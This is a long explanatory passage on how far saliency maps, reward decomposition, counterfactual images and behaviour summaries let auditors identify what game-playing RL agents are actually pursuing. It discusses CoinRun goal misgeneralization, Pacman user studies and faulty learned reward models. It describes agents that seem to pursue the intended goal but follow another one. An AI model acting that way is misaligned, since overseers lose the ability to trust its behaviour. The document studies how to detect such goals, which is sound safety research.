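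Potential-based shaping can give two different objectives exactly the same best decisions. Klassen describes a grid world in which an agent must pick up numbered flags on its way to a goal, and the potential rises with each flag. An agent that gets extra reward based on this potential has the same best route as one that doesn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises a similar concern about more capable systems, which may seem helpful because being helpful serves some other objective.

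### When a single change is enough

In favourable cases, one local explanation can distinguish two agents that make the same decision in pursuit of different goals. Suppose that a coin-seeking agent and an agent heading for the end wall both move right with probability 0.9 in an ordinary CoinRun frame. An auditor then erases only the coin. If the coin-seeker's probability of moving right falls to 0.4 and the other agent's stays at 0.9, occlusion assigns the coin a score of 0.5 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

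How much the auditor learns from a test depends on how much more likely the result is under one goal than the other. If the auditor erases the coin, a coin-seeker might keep moving right because coins have always been there, and a wall-seeker might hesitate because it used the coin as a landmark. If 90 per cent of coin-seekers but only 10 per cent of wall-seekers would change their move, seeing a change turns even odds into 9 to 1 that the agent is seeking the coin. If half of each group would change, the odds stay even. Putting the coin behind the agent would usually be a better test than erasing it, since a competent coin-seeker should then turn round.

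The test works only if the rival goals depend on different features and the auditor can change one feature without changing the other. That is hard for the weather reporter, because no word in its input stands for "what the evaluators would believe". The auditor would need a question that the evaluators would get wrong but that the auditor can answer correctly.

The change must also break the correlation that made the goals indistinguishable in training. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, so its goal could have been the colour or the shape. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Making the original line slightly paler would have left both explanations open. Breaking a correlation also makes the input unfamiliar, which could itself alter the agent's choice. The auditor should therefore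 check that erasing something of similar size, on which neither goal depends, doesn't have the same effect.

Choosing between two candidate objectives takes very little information. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm that compared ordinary CoinRun levels with 50 levels where the coin had moved, and produced two possible reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could choose the intended one by picking between two pictures, which provides one bit of information. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels. The standard agent collected it in 59.1 per cent, hardly better than the 55.5 per cent for a simple program that only moved right, so the standard agent's success rate alone was poor evidence that it was seeking coins.

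A test can only distinguish between goals that the auditor has thought of. Comparing the CoinRun critic's estimates with and without a coin was in effect a form of occlusion, and it gave evidence against the coin being the goal. But removing the coin leaves the end wall in place, so distinguishing "reach the end wall" from "move right" required a test with a wall that the agent could pass through.

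## What have saliency maps shown about game-playing agents and learned rewards?

An auditor needs an editable version of the game to move the coin or the end wall. Making a saliency map requires only the trained network and some recorded frames, so researchers have often used maps to work out what a game-playing agent is trying to do. Most of this work uses Atari games, which agents learn to play from screen pixels.

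### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted occlusion to agents. They blurred parts of the screen instead of covering them with a grey square, because a square adds edges and colours of its own. To test a point on the screen, they mixed the current frame I with a blurred copy B:

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B

The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, so only that area becomes blurry. If the ball in Pong is there, the network can still detect it but has less information about its exact position. The point's saliency for the policy is

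½ Σ [ℓₐ(I) − ℓₐ(I′)]²

where ℓₐ is the network's raw score for action a, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the sum runs over all the actions. For the critic, the saliency is ½[V(I) − V(I′)]², where V is the estimate of future reward. Because of the squaring, neither map shows whether an object made an action more likely or less likely.

The team used videos of these maps to explain how strong agents won. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable.

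That claim is plausible, but the map doesn't establish it. The network had memory, and the researchers blurred only the latest frame, so the agent could have used the ball's position in earlier frames. Playing the agent against a less predictable opponent would have tested the claim directly.

The maps were more useful for finding faults. The team's Ms. Pacman agents played badly, and it appeared from the maps that several of them were not tracking the ghosts. So the researchers checked the reward function and found no penalty for letting a ghost catch Ms. Pacman.

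Greydanus and colleagues also claimed that saliency can reveal when an agent earns high rewards for the wrong reasons. To test this, they added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that indicated an expert agent's most probable move, then trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 48 per cent thought the agent using the hints had the more robust strategy. After the students saw the maps, that fell to 26 per cent.

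This is good evidence that the method can detect dependence on particular pixels. But Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this is the only case in which the team verified a map, and that the team had inserted the correct answer themselves. The hints also had only one possible use, whereas a ghost can matter to an agent for several reasons.

### Explaining the chosen move

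The squared formula adds up changes to every action, including those the agent didn't take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it, although it plays no part in the trap. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would improve a different bishop move.

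Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), has two requirements. Specificity means that removing a feature should make the chosen action worse relative to the alternatives. Relevance means that a feature should count for less if removing it changes how the alternatives compare with each other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the expected future reward of each action, Q(a), into a share, exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q). Remove a feature and record the fall in the chosen action's share, Δp.
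2. Leave out the chosen action, calculate shares for the remaining actions, and measure how much removing the feature changes them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if the shares stay the same.
3. Convert D into a similarity score, K = 1 / (1 + D).
4. Combine the two numbers as 2KΔp / (K + Δp), their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose a CoinRun agent can move right, jump or go back, and these actions have scores of 2, 0 and 0. The table uses invented scores to show what the two formulas would give for three objects.

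| Object removed | New scores | Squared change | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Cloud | 1, −1, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw overhead | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.45 |

Removing the cloud lowers every score by 1, which doesn't affect the choice, so SARFA correctly assigns it no saliency. Removing the buzzsaw makes jumping as good as moving right. The relevance requirement lowers the buzzsaw's saliency from 0.48 to 0.45, even though the danger overhead could be the agent's main reason for not jumping. SARFA may therefore understate the importance of things an agent is trying to avoid.

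To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an accuracy of 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, outperforming two earlier methods. Chess players also solved more puzzles with its maps than without. But agreement with experts measures how plausible the maps seem to people, and Stockfish may not evaluate positions as people do.

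SARFA also considers each feature separately, and it can't highlight an empty square because it only removes pieces. For Atari games it still uses the earlier blur, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) notes, so any problems with unfamiliar inputs remain. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of single situations give no direct insight into a model's general behaviour.

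### Turning a map into a testable claim

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had been using saliency maps. Of 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents, 11 used maps to support claims about behaviour, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated a highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and one of those relied on additional saliency maps.

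Some of the claims were hard to test at all. One stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a standard form:

{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

The next step is to change the game in a way that should leave the claimed relationship intact. The team used Toybox, a version of Atari games with editable internal states, to move objects and let the game draw the new frame. They didn't blur pixels because that can produce a frame the game would never display. If the claim is correct, the saliency should follow the objects. They tested three claims about agents trained on Breakout and Amidar, using saliency maps based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

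The first claim concerned a well-known strategy in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. Greydanus and colleagues had found that their critic's saliency concentrated on the tunnel's location, and it is natural to infer that such agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways together. The saliency around the tunnel weakened when they moved it left and strengthened when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

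The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence, which undermines the map as evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels, since the researchers measured only saliency in this test and not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route, because the game is so predictable that the same score tends to occur at the same point. The team tested this by running the game with the score fixed, counting down from 3,000, changing at random, or repeatedly resetting to zero. These changes harmed the agent's performance to different degrees, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The correlations between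 the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

In this case, the map highlighted a feature that mattered, because an auditor who saw the score highlighted and then altered it would have found a real weakness. But the map gave almost no indication of which changes would do the most damage.

The third claim was that Amidar's enemies became more salient as they approached, because the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. The researchers had formed this impression by watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between saliency and distance for the five enemies. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, they detected no effect on any enemy's saliency.

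Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, suitable for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. In their experiments, three reasonable interpretations of the maps failed or remained unsupported when tested, and almost nobody had been testing such interpretations. The experiments covered one type of agent and two games, so they don't show how often saliency maps mislead.

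Later work has made the maps more systematic but has not solved this problem. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how saliency changes during training. It also describes an earlier finding that Atari agents' maps became more like human gaze patterns as the agents improved, but that similarity is not evidence that the agents had a person's goal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have applied the weight-randomisation test to five perturbation methods for agents, but passing that test would not show what an agent is pursuing.

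Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software to give researchers a complex system with a known mechanism on which to test explanations. Their version matches a standard emulator exactly on all 64 supported games and supplies gradients for the console's internal operations. Researchers can compare an explanation of how the joystick affects the screen with the console's actual workings. But a neural network that plays on the console is still a black box, so the rebuilt console provides no ground truth about the network's objective.

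### Would the maps have revealed the CoinRun agent's goal?

The most detailed attribution study of a CoinRun agent is *Understanding RL Vision*, which preceded the experiments with a displaced coin. Its researchers applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels:

A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA(x))/∂A dα

Here A(x) is the layer's activations for frame x, and F is the rest of the network, up to the critic's estimate. The baseline is a layer with no activation. The team combined the layer's channels into a few internal features and labelled each by looking at the frames that activated it most. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

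Coins usually had positive attribution, which the researchers describe as "good news" for the critic, while enemies had negative attribution. In one frame, the critic's estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin.

The team checked some of these findings by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels in which the agent died on a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures barely changed. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, because the team predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it. But making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised the share to 32.20 per cent, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

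When the researchers who had moved the coin in their own experiments ran this published network on their altered levels, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end, hitting the coin only by accident. An auditor who saw only the results above could reasonably have concluded that the agent's objective was to collect coins.

The original maps may still have been faithful to the critic. *Understanding RL Vision* warns that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could divide the credit between them in many ways. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. The estimate would be the same on every ordinary level, but the maps would look very different.

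On the altered levels, the coin generally stopped receiving positive attribution. This would have been a useful warning, although part of the change may be because those levels came from a slightly different version of the game. The warning also appeared only after the coin was moved, and anyone who had moved it could have seen the problem by watching the agent run past it.

The gradient maps that Langosco and colleagues drew for their own critic came closer to showing the agent's objective, since the prominence of the end wall cast doubt on whether the agent was pursuing the coin. The team ignored whether attributions were positive or negative, because buzzsaws sometimes received positive ones. But an auditor who predicted from these maps that the agent would stop at the wall would have been wrong, because the agent kept going when the wall was made permeable.

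Maps of the policy would also have trouble showing an objective like "move right", because no object on the screen corresponds to a direction. A faithful map for an agent with this objective might highlight gaps, enemies and platforms, because these determine when it has to jump, but nothing highlighted would represent the objective itself. A single recording from Armstrong and colleagues makes the objective much clearer. It shows an agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

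A fairer test of attribution would use two agents that behave alike on ordinary levels but have different goals. Shah and colleagues trained suitable agents. During training, one saw the coin only at the far right and learned to ignore it elsewhere, while another saw coins throughout the rightmost 20 per cent of the level and learned to pursue them anywhere. If researchers who didn't know which agent was which could identify the coin-seeker from saliency maps of ordinary levels, that would be evidence that the maps can help predict goals.

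### Explaining a learned reward function

Another approach is to explain the reward function instead of the agent. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward function, so developers train a network, called a reward model, on human demonstrations or judgements to predict reward, and can then train an agent to maximise its output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a reward model may be easier to understand than a skilled agent's policy. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can predict that a friend will drive them to the airport without knowing which turns the friend will take.

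One experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The researchers trained a reward model on correct rewards, giving it pictures of the grid before and after each move. The true rule uses both pictures because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, and only the first picture shows where the goal was. But the gradients were large only for the second picture. The researchers guessed that the model had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if not.

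They tested this with pictures they had made by hand:

- With no goal in the grid at all, the model output about 1, although the agent had achieved nothing.
- With two goals, it output about 0 when the agent reached one of them, because the other was still visible.
- With many goals, it output a negative number.

Michaud and colleagues used the gradient map to form the hypothesis and altered inputs to confirm it, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. They then trained agents with this faulty reward model in a grid that always had two goals. The agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because the model gave a reward of about 0 at a goal and slightly less everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option.

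The fault could still be disastrous in a different environment. If the grid contained an object that destroyed all the goals, the model would reward the agent for going to it. The map and the hand-made pictures had correctly described the reward model, but predicting behaviour also required knowing what an agent could do in its environment.

The same thing happened with Atari games. In Seaquest, the most salient part of the screen was the displayed score, which changes when the player earns a point. The model could therefore predict reward from that change without learning anything else about the game. In Breakout, the score changes one step too late to be useful for this, and the ball was the most salient object.

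| Seaquest | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score made the reward model's output much noisier. Yet the agent trained on that output earned 58 per cent as many points under the true reward as an agent trained on the true reward itself, compared with 41 per cent when the score was visible. One could correctly predict from the saliency map that the output would change, but not how useful the reward model would still be.

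Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Suppose two outcomes have rewards of 10 and 9. Doubling both rewards changes the outputs by 10 and 9 but leaves the agent's preference the same. Swapping them changes each output by only 1 but reverses the preference. Potential-based shaping can also alter rewards greatly without affecting the best policy. An explanation suited to reward functions would have to leave out differences that don't affect the best policy.

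### Comparing whole courses of action

A saliency map for a reward model explains the reward for one step, but an agent's decisions depend on the steps that follow. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore compares two short sequences of actions from the same starting point. For example, a reward model might give a car an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. The comparison suggests that the model penalises swerving, or perhaps getting close to the other lane.

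The method searches automatically for informative comparisons. It scores each candidate on six criteria:

- The rewards of the two sequences should differ substantially.
- The sequences should otherwise be similar.
- Each comparison should add something to those already shown.
- The starting point should be one where the choice of action matters.
- The alternative should be something that an agent trained on this reward might plausibly do.
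- Both sequences should be short.

The best version of the method uses a tree search. From each state in a recorded run, it tries possible next actions, randomly completes the sequence many times, and continues with the action that led to the best scores. A simpler version departs from the original run for three steps and then follows the trained policy.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a small simulated building, where an agent rescues people and fights a fire. They replaced the human user with a second neural network. This network learned from 800 comparisons, described by 46 hand-chosen features such as the average distance from an object, and then predicted the rewards of new sequences. It learned the most from comparisons produced by the tree search and the least from random ones. Of the six criteria, a large difference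 in reward was most strongly associated with how much the network learned.

However, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36 per cent of the variation in reward. The researchers suggest that possible causes include too few examples, information lost in the 46 features and noise in the reward function itself. The result shows that the comparisons contain usable information, but the study tested only one reward function and had no human participants, so it does not show that a person could use that information to find a fault.

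The search also favoured very short sequences, averaging 2.76 steps. These are easy to compare but could leave out the reasons for a longer plan. An auditor would learn little about the goal-destroying object in Michaud and colleagues' example if the comparisons ended before the agent reached it.

Even a complete explanation of a reward function might not reveal the goal of an agent trained on it. An auditor who perfectly understood the CoinRun reward could still have wrongly predicted that the agent would go back for a coin it had passed.

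## Can people identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions?

Researchers who draw saliency maps of game-playing agents usually know each agent's reward function before they look at the maps. A stricter test is to show explanations to people who don't know it and count how often they work out what the agent is pursuing. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to do this:

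1. Train several agents in the same environment, each with its own reward function.
2. Pick one agent and one state, and generate an explanation of the agent's decision there.
3. Show someone the state and the explanation, and ask them to choose the agent's goal from a list.
4. Compare the answer with the reward function that the agent trained on.

In a more common test, people predict the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so understanding one of them may reveal little about the rest. User studies of any kind are fairly rare in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents included one.

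### The Ms. Pacman experiment

Towers and colleagues gave this test to 100 people, using the hunter, survivor, death-seeker and dot-eater agents described earlier. They chose 20 game positions and explained what each of the four agents would do in every one, which made 80 questions for each explanation method. Each participant answered four questions for each of four methods:

- **Similar clips:** a video of what the agent did after a similar position during its training.
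- **Predicted rewards:** a chart of the reward that the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps, with a written summary.
- **Next action:** a sentence describing the agent's next move.
- **Saliency:** a SARFA map, which highlights what favours the chosen move over the alternatives.

The predicted rewards come from a modified network. An ordinary agent of this type estimates the total future reward of an action as a single number, Q, which hides when the rewards will arrive. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 at the next step both give Q = 0.9. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, developed temporal reward decomposition, in which the network outputs the parts of this total separately:

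Q(s, a) = q₀ + q₁ + … + q_N, with qᵢ = E[γⁱ × reward after i steps] for i < N

The last part, q_N, covers all later rewards. Training moves each qᵢ towards γ times the value of qᵢ₋₁ at the next state, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after one step. An agent that already plays well can learn these outputs with further training, and in three Atari games the modified agents came close to the original agents' scores.

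### How far were the scores from guessing?

With four goals to choose from, guessing would give an average of 100 correct answers out of 400. The standard deviation would be √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7 answers.

| Method | Correct answers out of 400 | Published accuracy | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 213 | 53.0% | +13.0 |
| Predicted rewards | 140 | 34.9% | +4.6 |
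| Next action | 115 | 28.7% | +1.7 |
| Saliency | 91 | 22.5% | −1.0 |

Guessing would produce between 83 and 117 correct answers about 95 per cent of the time, so the results for saliency and the next action are both compatible with guessing. The last column somewhat overstates the evidence, because each participant answered four questions per method and their answers may not be independent. Dependence between answers could not plausibly explain the result for similar clips.

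Individual scores follow the same pattern. If 100 people guessed at random, about five would get at least three of their four answers right. Five people did so with saliency maps, eight with the next action, nine with predicted rewards and 44 with similar clips. The best participant got nine of the 16 questions right.

### Which goals did people confuse?

Accuracy also depended on the goal. With similar clips, participants identified the hunter 69.3 per cent of the time but the dot-eater only 40.5 per cent, and they mistook the dot-eater for the hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. They identified the death-seeker only about 45 per cent of the time.

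When the explanations showed predicted rewards, accuracy was 50.5 per cent for the death-seeker and close to chance for the other three agents. Only the death-seeker had negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the sign of the rewards alone. Excluding the death-seeker, the method's score falls to about 30 per cent.

When shown the next action, participants were most accurate on the survivor, identifying its goal 46.5 per cent of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers across all agents. Choosing it that often at random would be correct for the survivor about 36 per cent of the time, so much of the apparent success came from a preference for that answer.

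With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants tended to mistake the dot-eater for the hunter, the hunter and the survivor for each other, and the death-seeker for the dot-eater. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misread the maps because the features they think matter for a goal differ from those the networks use. This is plausible, and confusion between the hunter and the survivor is unsurprising, since both flee from ordinary ghosts.

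The evidence for consistent misreading is weak, though. If everyone had guessed, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four goals about 32 per cent of the time, or (3/4)⁴. The clearest case is the death-seeker, which 37 of 100 answers identified as the dot-eater, compared with about 25 expected from guessing. But with 12 possible confusions, one could easily be this large by chance. It is safer to conclude that the maps did not help people identify goals than that they led people towards particular wrong ones.

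### Did people know when they were wrong?

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table combines the top two ratings as "confident" and the bottom two as "unconfident".

| Method | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Unconfident answers | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 271 | 57% | 37 | 38% |
| Predicted rewards | 180 | 37% | 88 | 35% |
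| Next action | 220 | 28% | 51 | 33% |
| Saliency | 188 | 24% | 97 | 18% |

Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with similar clips. Across all four methods, participants were confident in 859 answers and got 38 per cent of those right. An auditor would have had no good reason to feel sure about a goal after looking at a saliency map.

Overall ratings of the methods were no more reliable. Participants rated the next action 3.50 out of 5 on average for how well it helped them understand the agent's goal, almost the same as the 3.56 for similar clips, although they identified the goal correctly about half as often with the next action. Predicted rewards had the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers had warned that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rate it highly, without testing whether it helps them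 do anything.

### What the test can and can't measure

The test scores participants' answers against the reward function each agent was trained on. This is reasonable for Ms. Pacman agents with clearly different strategies, but it would fail in a case of goal misgeneralization. In a CoinRun version of the test, a participant who correctly answered "move right" would be marked wrong because the agent was trained with a reward for collecting the coin.

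The list of goals makes the task easier than a real audit, in which nobody supplies the candidates, but showing only one position per question makes it harder. In an empty corridor, all four agents might make the same move and have similar explanations, so even an ideal reader would have to guess. It is difficult to say whether 53 per cent is a poor score or close to the best possible without knowing how many of the questions an ideal reader could answer.

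Towers and colleagues also noticed that the agents occasionally made moves that were bad for their own goals, and a sentence describing such a move could mislead even a careful reader. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the researchers had no attention checks to identify people who were rushing.

The most successful local explanation was in effect a sample of behaviour, which is the biggest problem for anyone hoping to use such explanations. It showed people clips of what the agent had done next at a similar moment in training, but didn't identify what caused the decision. No group simply watched the agent play on from the position in question, so the experiment can't show whether the clips are any better than that. An agent with the wrong goal may also look normal in training. For the original CoinRun agent, every clip would have come from a level with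 the coin at the far right.

### Splitting the reward by type

Earlier studies had more success with explanations that split an agent's expected reward by type instead of by time. This method, reward decomposition, trains a separate estimate for each type of reward c, and the agent acts on their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

A user sees a bar for each type. A driving agent might have one bar for speed, one for changing lanes and one for keeping to the right.

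*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no training in AI. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and chose which of four areas to attack. Participants saw 14 of its decisions with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, and then described how the agent made its choices. Those who saw both gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The evidence of a benefit was stronger for reward bars (p = 0.012) than for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

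The reward bars also exposed a fault that was not apparent from the agent's behaviour. The agent often predicted large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. It had sometimes acted at random during training, and its estimates still allowed for random attacks on its own side. Once trained, it appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Only eight participants noticed these overestimates, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This is an advantage over watching the agent play, although the participants found an error in its predictions, not a different goal.

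Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Participants had to predict the agent's next target before each explanation, and no group was best throughout. For three of the 14 decisions, the participants who saw all the explanations did worst and those who saw none did best. Some of those who saw all the explanations tried to consider every bar and map, while people without them used simple rules such as "attack the weakest enemy".

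Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked more directly about preferences in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. The study had 127 participants for a driving simulator and 159 for Pacman. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, participants with reward bars scored about 60 per cent of the maximum.

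People still had trouble when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants judged its preferences correctly 18 per cent of the time from clips of ordinary driving, 44 per cent when they saw reward bars for ordinary moments, and 55 per cent when they saw reward bars for moments when the choice of action mattered most. A Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills was even harder to judge, and no group was right more than 31 per cent of the time. With three possible answers, guessing would give 33 per cent.

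The Pacman result is somewhat circular, because participants who read the bars correctly were partly reproducing the method the researchers used to decide what each agent preferred. The size of each reward did not determine an agent's preference, since ordinary pills are worth little but are very common. Septon and colleagues therefore relied on each agent's actions and its Q-values, the same kind of number that the bars display.

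Reward decomposition also has to be part of the agent's training, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. The developers choose the types of reward. If they chose coins and survival for a CoinRun agent, the explanation would have a bar for each but none for reaching the end of the level. The method can show how an agent weighs the rewards its developers thought of, but it can't represent a goal they didn't think of.

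### Choosing which moments to show

Another approach is to show people a short summary of an agent's behaviour. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, selected moments from recorded Pacman games by how much the agent's choice mattered:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

If going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 9.9, the choice hardly matters and I = 0.1. If a ghost reduces the value of going right to 2, then I = 8 and the moment is a good candidate for the summary. The algorithm, called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, skips moments that closely resemble ones it has already chosen. An earlier version subtracted the lowest Q instead of the second-highest, but Atari agents often ignore some redundant joystick moves, so the lowest Q can be meaningless.

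The study had 133 participants and three agents: one with the game's usual rewards, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for dying. Participants watched five short clips of each agent, with or without saliency maps, and selected the objects they thought mattered most to that agent's strategy. The table shows their average scores, with points deducted for wrong choices.

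| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Randomly chosen moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |

Showing clips of important moments clearly helped. Adding saliency maps to these clips made no difference, and adding them to random clips may have made those harder to interpret. The maps did seem to improve people's written descriptions of strategies when combined with important moments. The average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13, but this could be chance (p = 0.088). Participants who saw the maps were better at recognising that the agents relied on the area around Pacman, while those who saw important moments were better at identifying what the agents were trying to get.

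This fits the distinction between what influences a decision and what the decision is for. Huber and colleagues suspected that the agents paid little direct attention to their goals, in which case a faithful map would not highlight those goals. An agent seeking a distant power pill might need to look mostly at the next corner of the maze.

### Showing what would change the agent's mind

A counterfactual image shows a similar game position in which the agent would act differently. If Pacman takes a long route to a pill, but the image shows that it would take the short one without a certain ghost there, it is probably avoiding that ghost. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained an image-generating network to make these images for three Pacman agents. One agent pursued blue ghosts, one power pills and one survival. Participants saw five positions for each agent and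 chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning one point per agent.

The 30 people who saw no counterfactual images scored an average of 0.80 out of 3. The 28 who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw images from the new method averaged 1.65. The improvement from 0.80 to 1.65 is statistically significant, and it is the best evidence among these studies that a post-hoc local explanation can help people understand an agent's goal.

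All three groups started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded anyone in the image groups who never looked at the explanations. They could not exclude equally careless people from the group without images, which may have exaggerated the benefit. For the Pacman agents, the new images produced the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, so many of them misrepresented what would change the agent's decision. Participants may have learned by noticing which objects the images tended to alter, even when the images were inaccurate.

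Better understanding did not help people choose an agent for a job. The groups did equally well at saying which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. Someone can know that an agent hunts blue ghosts without knowing that this earns more points than staying alive. People with the new images were also no more satisfied than those without any, and people with the older images were less satisfied despite their higher scores. In a more recent experiment on teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), summaries of which agent did which task improved people's answers, but people's ratings showed only a limited preference for the summaries.

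### Is the explanation or the reader at fault?

A low score may mean that the explanation lacks the necessary information or that people can't extract it. Both seem to have happened in the Ms. Pacman experiment. Training would not help a reader tell apart the matching saliency maps of a hunter and a survivor fleeing the same ghost.

The predicted rewards contain much more information. The survivor's reward is the same at every step, while the dot-eater typically earns 1 every two or three steps and the hunter earns 1 every 20 to 30. Someone who knew these patterns could often identify the agent from an accurate chart, yet participants were close to chance on three of the four goals. Better instructions might have made a large difference here.

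Practice can help with saliency maps too. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether a map matched the Pacman clip they had just watched. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. But participants could match a map to a clip just by recognising objects, without working out why those objects mattered.

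There is little evidence on whether expertise in AI helps. In the 2020 study of strategy summaries, 17 of the people who compared agents had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Among them, those who saw important moments with saliency maps chose the better agent in 2.5 out of 3 comparisons on average, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the same moments without maps. But each group had only four or five people, and experts did about as well as everyone else on the question about strategies. Training people could correct one mistake seen in pilot studies, where some participants thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what to look at.

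People do better when the question suits the explanation. Greydanus and colleagues asked participants what information their Breakout agent with the hint pixels mainly used. After watching ordinary video, 67.7 per cent said the ball, but after seeing saliency maps, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels.

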